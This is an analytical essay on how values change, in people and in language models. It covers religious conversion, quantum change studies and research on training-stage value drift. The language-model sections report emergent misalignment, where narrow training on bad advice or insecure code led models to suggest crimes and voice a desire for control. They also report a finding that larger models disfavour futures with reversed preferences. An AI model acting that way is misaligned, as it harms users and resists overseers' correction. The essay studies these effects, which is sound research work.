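In the 2006 paper she adds that people can't have reasons for their most fundamental choices, because reasons always come from within some framework. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, objects that this treats a person's beliefs and norms like the axioms of a deductive system, whereas people can't list all their beliefs and often take a commitment to be fundamental, then later find it superficial. They also revise their norms when these lead to results they dislike, much as scientists revise a theory that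 keeps failing tests. One of Ben-Menahem's examples is a teenager who discovers that her mother secretly eats on a holy fast day. The discovery may raise doubts that eventually lead her to leave the religion for good reasons, even though it isn't itself an argument against the religion.

Ben-Menahem's objection seems right, and it makes wholesale change less mysterious. The teenager can criticise her religion by standards of sincerity that she holds both before and after she leaves. Someone could replace most of her values this way, a few at a time, by relying on the values she still holds to reject others. The philosopher Menachem Fisch, whom Ben-Menahem discusses, thinks something outside the person must start the process, and that a sometimes long period of ambivalence follows. Ben-Menahem doubts that an outside prompt is necessary, since Einstein started to overturn Newton's physics by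 thinking about a puzzle that Newton himself had noticed. But the ambivalence is plausible, and Hansson's sets of rankings can represent it as the period after a person loses a settled preference and before she acquires the opposite one.

### The priest who stops believing in God

A priest who has spent half his life in celibate service to God might, after a personal crisis and a great deal of reading, stop believing in God and leave the Church to become a nurse. His values would seem to have changed completely. But one could argue that his terminal values had always been to be happy, help people and understand the universe, and that he served God because he thought this was the way to do it.

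That reply makes an unnecessary assumption, because a loss of belief could explain why the priest left even if he valued serving God for its own sake. Suppose he gives serving God a weight of 0.7 and helping others a weight of 0.3. On serving God, parish work scores 0.9 and nursing 0.3 if God exists, but both score 0 if he does not. On helping others, parish work scores 0.6 and nursing 0.8. At first the priest thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that God exists. Each of the four changes in the table would, on its own, lead him to leave.

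| Change | Staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| New belief: the chance that God exists falls to 5 per cent | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Reweighting: serving God 0.2, helping others 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Reevaluation: on serving God, parish work now scores 0.3 and nursing 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Adoption: having a family enters with weight 0.4 (staying scores 0, leaving 0.9) | 0.78 | 0.80 |

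In the case of new belief, serving God still has a weight of 0.7, but it has little effect on his choice because he thinks neither job is likely to serve any god. He is like a father who still cares about his only child after the child has died, even if he no longer does anything for him.

We know that the priest lost his belief. To find out whether anything else changed, one could ask him what he would do if he became convinced that God exists after all. If only his belief has changed, he should say that he would go back, because staying would again be worth 0.78 and leaving 0.44. If he would still stay away, at least one of the other changes has probably happened, and his reasons might show which. He might say that God's wishes no longer matter much to him, or that he wants children. He might also say that caring for the sick is the best way to serve God. This last answer is ambiguous.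 If he has always wanted to do whatever God wants and has revised his opinion of what that is, the change is derived. It is a reevaluation only if his own standard of good service has changed.

The answers may also depend on when someone asks. A year after leaving, the priest might still long for a God to serve. After twenty years without prayer, the longing may be gone, as the smoker's craving gave way to an aversion. The change would then have started as a change in a derived value and ended as the loss of a terminal value.

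His behaviour while he still believed can help to test the claim that he only obeyed God as a means. If he kept rules that he thought did nobody any good, obedience probably mattered to him in itself, although he may have trusted God to have reasons he couldn't see. His values may also have changed before his beliefs did. A priest who has fallen in love with a parishioner may start to find the arguments against God more convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* includes love among its examples of experiences that can change what people know and what they prefer at the same time.

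The same analysis applies to people who gain a belief. St Paul was devoted to God both before and after his conversion on the road to Damascus. He persecuted Christians because he thought they were offending God, and he preached Christianity once he believed that Jesus came from God. His life changed drastically, but his desire to serve God may have stayed the same.

### Quantum change

The largest set of before-and-after reports discussed here comes from *The Landscape of Quantum Change*, by the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca (2001). They use the term "quantum change" for a sudden, vivid and lasting transformation that people experience as good for them. According to Guilford Press' *Quantum Change*, they found their participants by asking in a local newspaper for stories of unexpected personal transformation. They interviewed 55 people, on average eleven years after the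 experience. More than four in five said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Miller and C'de Baca distinguish two types, which they place at opposite ends of a continuum. In the *insightful* type, a person suddenly sees something about her life and is certain it is true. In the *mystical* type, she feels that something greater than herself is acting on her. Even the insights don't feel like conclusions reached by reasoning.

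The interviewers gave people a list of 50 values and asked which had mattered most to them before and after the experience. Spirituality & Health's *Anatomy of a Quantum Change* (2012) describes the results as a value system turned upside down.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Spirituality | From the bottom third to first place | From the bottom third to third place |
| Values that fell sharply | Achievement, adventure, comfort, fame, fun, power, being respected | Fitting in, faithfulness to others, safety, self-control |
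| Family | Stayed high and became more central | Stayed high but became less central |

"Upside down" is an exaggeration, because family was near the top both times. The changes also differed by sex. On Schwartz's circle, the values that fell for men were mostly self-enhancement, pleasure and excitement, while those that fell for women were mostly conservation values. Spirituality rose most, but it isn't one of Schwartz's ten values, so a survey limited to those ten could have missed the biggest change.

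The rankings don't show whether spirituality was a new value for the men or one they already held that gained weight. According to *Life enjoys taking us by surprise*, a Red Deer Advocate column about the research, the men's top five values had been wealth, adventure, achievement, pleasure and respect, and spirituality "wasn't even on the list". But a value outside someone's top five, or even in the bottom third of 50, can still have some weight. Someone who ranked spirituality fortieth may have cared about it a little or not at all.

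Ranks also don't measure how far the weights moved. Suppose a man's 50 weights are evenly spaced from 0.015 to 0.025. The value in fortieth place has a weight of about 0.017, and raising that weight to 0.026 would put the value first. His ranking would change dramatically, although no single value ever had much influence on him. Most people's weights are probably less equal. Still, an interviewer who wanted to find out how much a convert's priorities had changed would have to ask what she would give up for a value now and what she would have given up for it before.

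Individual stories are sometimes easier to classify than the rankings. One woman used to think good and evil were only matters of individual perception. After her experience she sensed evil as something real, and she felt guilty about living with her boyfriend. If she had always wanted to avoid any evil that was real, her guilt comes from a new belief. If she had never cared about avoiding it, she gained a value as well as the belief. Another woman heard a voice telling her she didn't have to drink any more, and she never wanted to drink again. She lost a craving, but she may have wished to be rid of it for years, in which case her view of a good life could be much the same as before.

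People also described what had stayed the same. A nurse said she was still a nurse and felt the same compassion for others, and another was still talkative and still had trouble with her temper. Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) review research on religious conversion and conclude that it has little effect on basic personality traits but can greatly change a person's goals and sense of meaning. Talkativeness isn't a terminal value, so a convert may seem unchanged to her friends and still want very different things. But the nurse's compassion probably is one, and if it survived, the change did not replace all her values.

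### Memory, selection and the stories people know

A basic weakness of these reports is that nobody measured the participants' values before the experience. People described their earlier values from memory about a decade later, when many of them thought poorly of their old lives. A man who now thinks he used to be shallow may remember caring more about money than he did. Most participants could recall the experience in vivid detail, but that doesn't show that they accurately remembered their priorities in the year before it.

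Some of the change may also be ordinary ageing. In the Dutch surveys, excitement became less important over twelve years in every generation except the oldest, and the men's loss of interest in adventure fits that trend. The women's results are harder to explain this way, because the women came to value safety less, while security became slightly more important in every Dutch generation. A control group of people of the same age, recalling their values from eleven years earlier, would have helped separate the effect of the experience from that of age.

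The newspaper request affected who took part. People whose new values faded after a month had less reason to answer, as did people harmed by a sudden change, so it is not surprising that nearly all the participants described their change as lasting and good. *Defining Transformative Experiences*, a review of the wider literature, finds the claim that such changes are positive the most questionable part of the usual definition. Miller reports in *Featured Research* that the participants were far more alike after the experience than before it. Selection could also explain this, because the request selected people by how their change turned out and not by what they were like beforehand.

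Ten years after the first study, the researchers interviewed 30 of the 55 again. Most still remembered the experience vividly. Some described a single event that had changed how they lived, others had gone through further changes, and some now saw the experience as one part of a longer process. This makes it unlikely that the first interviews had only recorded a temporary mood. But the other 25 may have been less satisfied, and a second interview can't show what anyone valued before the original event. It could at least test their memories, because if people described their old values as worse in the second interview than in the first, their accounts of how far they had changed would be less credible.

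People may also fit their memories to stories they have heard. *De profundis* examines Alcoholics Anonymous, which accepts that spiritual transformation can be gradual, although nearly all the examples in its main text, the Big Book, are sudden. In these examples, the drinker hits bottom, feels contrition and then surrenders to a higher power. A member who stopped drinking over two difficult years might well pick out one evening as the turning point because other members tell their stories that way.

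Published accounts may also overrepresent sudden, dramatic changes. In *Transformational Change*, White (2004) presents seven people, including Malcolm X and Alcoholics Anonymous co-founder Bill Wilson, whose recoveries from addiction inspired larger movements. Such recoveries are likely to make good stories, and people who changed slowly are less likely to become famous for it.

The participants' surprise is weak evidence that their values changed suddenly. Someone whose commitment to her old life had been weakening without her noticing would be surprised too. Their feeling that the change came from outside is also weak evidence that it did, because people often don't know what causes their own moods and desires.

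Researchers who ask about intense experiences without looking for changed values hear more varied reports. In *Learning from boundlessness*, a study of people who had had psychedelic experiences, 88 per cent reported some change in how they understood themselves, but only 23 per cent described a shift in purpose and values. Greater self-insight was reported by 42 per cent, and 11 per cent felt closer to their true desires. People in this last group may be right that they have learned what they already valued, but we can't tell from their reports alone, because they may instead have acquired new desires that now seem to have been theirs all along.

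A prospective study would avoid many of these problems by measuring the values of a large group of people and then waiting for some of them to convert. The group would have to be very large if such changes are rare. If one person in 500 had a quantum change each year, a survey of 5,000 people would include about ten cases a year. William Miller thinks such changes are not all that uncommon, but his study can't be used to estimate how common they are, because nobody knows how many of the newspaper's readers had no such experience.

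### Values that people acquire slowly

A person can also acquire a completely new value without any sudden experience. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work towards a value whose worth they can't yet fully see. Suppose a man finds string quartets dull but suspects that he is missing something, so he takes a class, expecting to care more about them by the end. He can predict the direction of the change, so he isn't just learning what he already values. He is also trying to change, so he isn't drifting.

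His reasons for taking the class are hard to state. If he could already hear what is good about quartets, he wouldn't need the class, and if he only wanted to impress his friends, he could stop once they were impressed. Callard calls reasons like his *proleptic*. He acts on a partial grasp of the value and expects to replace his present reasons with better ones as he understands it better.

In a weighted sum, his scores for the quartets and the weight on music would change together. At first nearly all quartets sound alike to him and get about the same score, so even a large weight on music would hardly affect which ones he chose to hear. As he learns to notice more, his scores spread out, and the weight rises because he finds more in the music to care about. In his first week he couldn't have ranked the quartets in a way that predicted which he would love ten years later, whereas the man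 who came to care about animal suffering could have ranked the ten dishes beforehand.

Stigler and Becker would say that he always wanted music appreciation and has become better at producing it. A critic might suggest instead that he always wanted to be cultured and that music is a means to this. One could test the critic's idea by asking whether he would give up listening if he could keep his reputation for good taste. If he would refuse, he now values music for its own sake, even if he first went to the class out of vanity.

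Callard's account is a philosophical analysis without measurements, so it doesn't show how many people acquire values this way. But it fits the reports of quantum change, in which many participants described their experience as the start of a process, and some said it was still going on more than a decade later. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", had his transforming experience during a storm at sea in 1748. He then made several slaving voyages, as a mate and then as a captain, before he changed his life. He may have gained a concern for enslaved people at once and acted on it late, but it seems at least as likely that he gained a new faith first and took years to learn what it should make him care about.

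Ullmann-Margalit recommends small steps to people who face a big decision. A couple can live together before they marry, and a professor can teach abroad for a term before she takes a permanent post there. The advice is sensible, but each step may change what the person values. After a term abroad, the professor knows more about the job and may have started to value the life that goes with it. If so, she will judge the permanent post partly by values she acquired during the trial.

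## Language models measured before and after training

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, allow a better before-and-after comparison of values than people's reports of conversion, which rely on memory. Developers can save a copy of a model at any point in training and later put the same questions to every copy. Training usually has three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, developers adjust it to favour answers that people or other models rated more highly.

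These measurements capture expressed preferences, meaning what a model chooses or writes when asked, which may not be terminal values. A model might pick an outcome only as a means to another, or only because training made that answer likely, and it may have no terminal values at all.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which each would prefer. They usually repeated each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

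They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome x has an average utility $m_x$, and its utility varies around that average from one answer to the next, with variance $s_x^2$. The chance that the model chooses x over y depends on the gap between their averages, divided by their combined spread, S:

$$\text{chance of choosing } x = \Phi\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{S}\right), \qquad S^2 = s_x^2 + s_y^2$$

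Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. Random answers would produce circular preferences like the stamp collector's in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices between new pairs more accurately. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

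This is good evidence that a utility function can summarise many of these choices, but the fitted function gives each of the 500 outcomes its own number, as if every outcome were a separate value, so it doesn't show how much weight each value gets. To look for reweighting, one would have to find pairs of outcomes that differ on only one value. The list contains a few, such as receiving $10 and receiving $500,000. If retraining made a model choose the $10, a new positive weight on money couldn't explain the change.

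Mazeika and colleagues come closer to measuring weights when they estimate exchange rates. They ask about different quantities N of a good X and fit the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, trades about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If both countries have the same a, this rate means their values of b differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a. If their values of a differ, the rate depends on how many lives are at stake.

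Many of the 500 outcomes, such as receiving money or cloud storage, look like means to other ends. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value outcomes as means, using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. For example, if a promotion is worth 1 and no promotion 0, and hard work gives a 70 per cent chance of promotion while slacking gives 20 per cent, then hard work should be worth 0.7 and slacking 0.2, provided they matter only as means to promotion. Larger models' utilities fitted this kind of pattern better. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely.

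The same scenarios could help classify a change. If retraining halved the value of a promotion, the gap between working and slacking should also halve, from 0.5 to 0.25. If the gap shrank while the promotion kept its value, the model's predictions about work would more likely have changed, which is a derived change.

The fitted utilities are poor predictors of what models write when they aren't choosing between two options. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 per cent of the time. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so the trends with model size may not have continued.

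### Whether rewording changes the answers

If a model's preferences depended on how a question was worded, a change between two tests might not be due to training. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from all these versions correlated strongly.

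The overall ranking is therefore unlikely to be an accident of wording. But even when the correlation across hundreds of outcomes is high, many pairs of outcomes with nearly equal utilities can switch order, and a small reweighting would mainly affect those pairs. So the method seems better at detecting large changes than small ones.

The order of the options also affects the answers. On close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer A whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by Anthropic, tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference in a forced choice. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better. This supports their interpretation, although a model that ignored the outcomes on those questions would give the same answers.

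All these versions still present a choice between two outcomes, and changing the kind of question may matter more. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked outright, even though its exchange rates imply that it does. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) cites a finding by Shen, Clark and Mitra that the values models state often diverge from their choices in concrete situations. It isn't obvious which of these answers, if any, should count as the model's values, so researchers tracking a change should at least use more than one kind of question.

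### Retraining a model's preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace the preferences of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had a larger model play citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and six of these simulated citizens voted on each question. They then trained Llama to give the same answers in the same proportions. To limit side effects, they penalised changes in its internal activity on ordinary text, which is a practical version of Hansson's rule of least change.

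On 2,550 test questions, the model's agreement with the citizens' majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Each question had two possible answers, so between 17 and 36 per cent of the model's answers must have changed. The training and test questions paired outcomes from the same set of 373, so the model could do well by learning a new number for each outcome. Its political leanings on US policies also shifted, which Mazeika and colleagues take as evidence that the change generalised.

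The measurements before and after training don't separate the change into new weights and new scores. It is also unclear how deep the change went, because when answering open questions, the model named its highest-utility outcome only 36.6 per cent of the time before retraining and 30.0 per cent afterwards.

Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as one would expect from the argument for goal preservation. But a model can rate such a future badly without trying to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that models actively resist changes to their values.

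### Which stage of training moves expressed values

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed models through the later stages of training. The researchers asked each saved copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. Another model estimated the probabilities that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The researchers define a model's value on a topic as these three probabilities, each averaged over the model's answers on that topic.

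Supervised fine-tuning moved these averages early and sometimes by a large amount. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became more supportive of immigration, by 0.15. The models picked up the balance of their training data. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 per cent of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The people who compiled these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

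Bhatia and colleagues then tested three preference optimisation methods. PPO trains a separate model to score answers and penalises moving far from the starting model. DPO directly raises the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the starting model. SimPO does not use the starting model, and it stops widening the preferred answer's lead once that lead reaches a fixed margin. The table shows how much the supportive share changed.

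| Training data and topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard data, abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Standard data, immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Standard data, climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Pairs with opposite stances (supportive one preferred), immigration | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from standard data as minimal. That seems too strong for climate change, where two of the three methods produced larger shifts than Alpaca did on immigration. Their explanation for the small shifts is still plausible. In standard data, the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style or length but express much the same stance, so they provide little signal for changing the model's stance. When the researchers wrote pairs with opposite stances, DPO had a large effect. They also cite a 2026 blog post by Engels and colleagues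 that reports a similar pattern for safety training.

A stance on immigration is usually not a terminal value. People support immigration to help refugees, to increase prosperity or for other reasons, so a change of stance could come from new beliefs, new weights on existing values or new values. Or the model may mainly have learned to sound neutral, because WildChat's answers come from a chatbot that often declined to take sides. Asking the model to choose between two immigration policies could show whether it still favoured one side.

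### A narrow lesson with broad effects

*Emergent misalignment* is the closest thing to a conversion in language models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 answers with security flaws to programming requests. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

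Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when they asked it for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. Rewarding a model for wrong answers did, even though a reward carries much less information than a set of examples to copy.

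The change is only partial. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the models' answers to open questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent after training on good advice. The kind of misalignment also depended on the training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. These models behave more like a changing mixture of characters than like a person who has replaced one settled outlook with another.

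### Whether the change puts more weight on something old

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the change inside GPT-4o using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject or style. They compared features before and after the harmful training and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature, which was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Several others responded to sarcasm.

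They could turn such a feature up or down by adding a multiple of its direction, d, to the network's internal activity, h:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The original GPT-4o gave misaligned answers when α was positive, and the misaligned models gave fewer of them when α was negative. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many characters during pre-training, including some villains. In their account, training on bad advice strengthens the villains because these characters make bad advice more likely, and the model then shows their other behaviour too.

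Vetter and colleagues found much the same in their four models. Harmful training strengthened features for manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to remove a chatbot's restrictions, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Strengthening a single feature in one model made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, more than any of the harmful training had. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as likely causes made answers misaligned. The features training had changed most did not have the largest effects, so a feature can evidently grow stronger without causing the new behaviour.

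This is fairly strong evidence that the change relies on something the model already had. One weakness is that the sparse autoencoder in Wang and colleagues' study learned its features from GPT-4o's pre-training data, so it may not contain a feature for anything that later training created. The method is therefore likely to find old features whether or not new ones exist. The steering results partly address this. Turning down one old feature reduced the misalignment rate of some of Vetter and colleagues' misaligned models to about 1 per cent, so any new features in those models can't have been enough on their own to cause the misalignment.

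The misaligned models don't simply return to how they were before their safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored pre-trained and misaligned models on the same questions. On the larger sets of questions, the scores had an average correlation of about 0.3, so the pre-trained model's scores accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the misaligned models' scores.

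Even if the features existed before training, the strength of a feature isn't a weight in a utility function. A model may be able to represent a villain without sharing the villain's values, just as a novelist can write a murderer's lines without valuing murder. If strengthening the feature gives the model new aims, many of its preferences change at once, including how it judges harm to people. In a weighted sum, that could require several new weights, a reversal or a new component value function. The change looks more like Critch's compromise between outlooks, in which the outlooks stay the same and their influence shifts. To compare these descriptions, researchers could fit utilities to the same model before and after harmful training and check whether its preferences reverse between outcomes that differ only in how many people suffer.

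The old material may also affect behaviour only after the right kind of training. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents didn't reliably produce emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did. Zhang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training on unpopular human-written answers to chemistry questions from a website. Both results fit the idea that learning how to answer matters more than reading about villains, though the popular chemistry answers also caused some misalignment.

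### How quickly the change comes and goes

Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment begins with a sharp transition. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this transition while training a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Misaligned answers quickly became more common when the risky training began. The researchers saw a sudden turn in the direction of learning at around step 200, but it did not recur in later phases. Such internal signs also didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment mostly grew as the model fitted its narrow training data better, which suggests a more gradual process.

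Scoring answers with a cutoff can make a gradual change look abrupt. Rao and colleagues, like others in the field, count a coherent answer as misaligned only if another model rates its alignment below 30 out of 100. If a typical answer's score fell steadily from 90 to 35, the misalignment rate might hardly change, then jump as scores passed 30. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a continuous measure, the likelihood of fixed harmful answers relative to harmless ones. After harmful training in medicine, finance or sport, this relative likelihood rose for nine of ten test pairs in each case. The paper compares only the start and end of training, but researchers could apply the same measure at every step.

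A model can also change internally before its behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on different mixtures of good and bad examples. When 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although none of the answers were misaligned. Misalignment appeared by 25 per cent for health advice and by 75 per cent for code. Similarly, the player's concern for others grows without affecting her choices until she starts to cooperate.

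Steady evidence could make a model switch rapidly from one character to another. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 in favour of a helpful character over a villain, and the villain is three times as likely as the helpful character to produce each bad example. By Bayes' theorem, the villain's probability rises from 0.1 per cent to 7.5 per cent after four examples and 87 per cent after eight.

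But this model predicts that undoing thousands of bad examples would take thousands of equally informative good ones. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misalignment that 6,000 insecure ones had caused. Good health advice worked almost as well, although the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code. Rao and colleagues at first saw recovery after only 40 examples, but then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. When they used answers of similar length, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. This shows that an apparent return to old values can partly depend on a superficial feature such as length, though it doesn't refute the result for GPT-4o, which used different data.

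### Drift within a session

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. A conversation normally doesn't change them and only adds text for the model to respond to. If the model's preferences drift during a long session, a new session without that text starts with the original preferences. Drift within a session is therefore more like a temporary change in salience than a lasting change in the weights of a utility function.

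Mazeika and colleagues found little drift of this kind. They placed their questions inside long records of software work and tracked the utilities of seven outcomes as they showed the models more of each record. GPT-4o-mini's utilities barely changed, and GPT-4o's overall ranking was much the same with and without the records. The test is weak because software records give a model no reason to reconsider how much it values a child's life.

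Atif and colleagues used conversations that could plausibly change someone's mind. They gave about 1,200 simulated people values and backgrounds from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and had them discuss subjects such as retirement age and automation. Each character averaged about six conversations and carried a summary of earlier ones into the next. Another model labelled the values the characters expressed. The table uses the stricter of the study's two standards.

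| Model playing the characters | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

From the beginning, most characters failed to express their assigned values, and few changed much after that. The low drift rates may partly come from the method, which compares the first two conversations with the whole history, including those two. The rates are also hard to interpret because a character that never expressed its assigned values can't lose them. The stability may instead come from the underlying model's usual way of arguing.

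Two further results support that reading. Characters instructed to be persuasive had three to five times the odds of departing from their assigned values. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only the values, without the characters' backgrounds, the share of characters that expressed them at the start rose to 71 per cent, in a smaller sample of 82. In both cases the assigned values stayed the same, and only the other instructions changed how often the characters expressed them.
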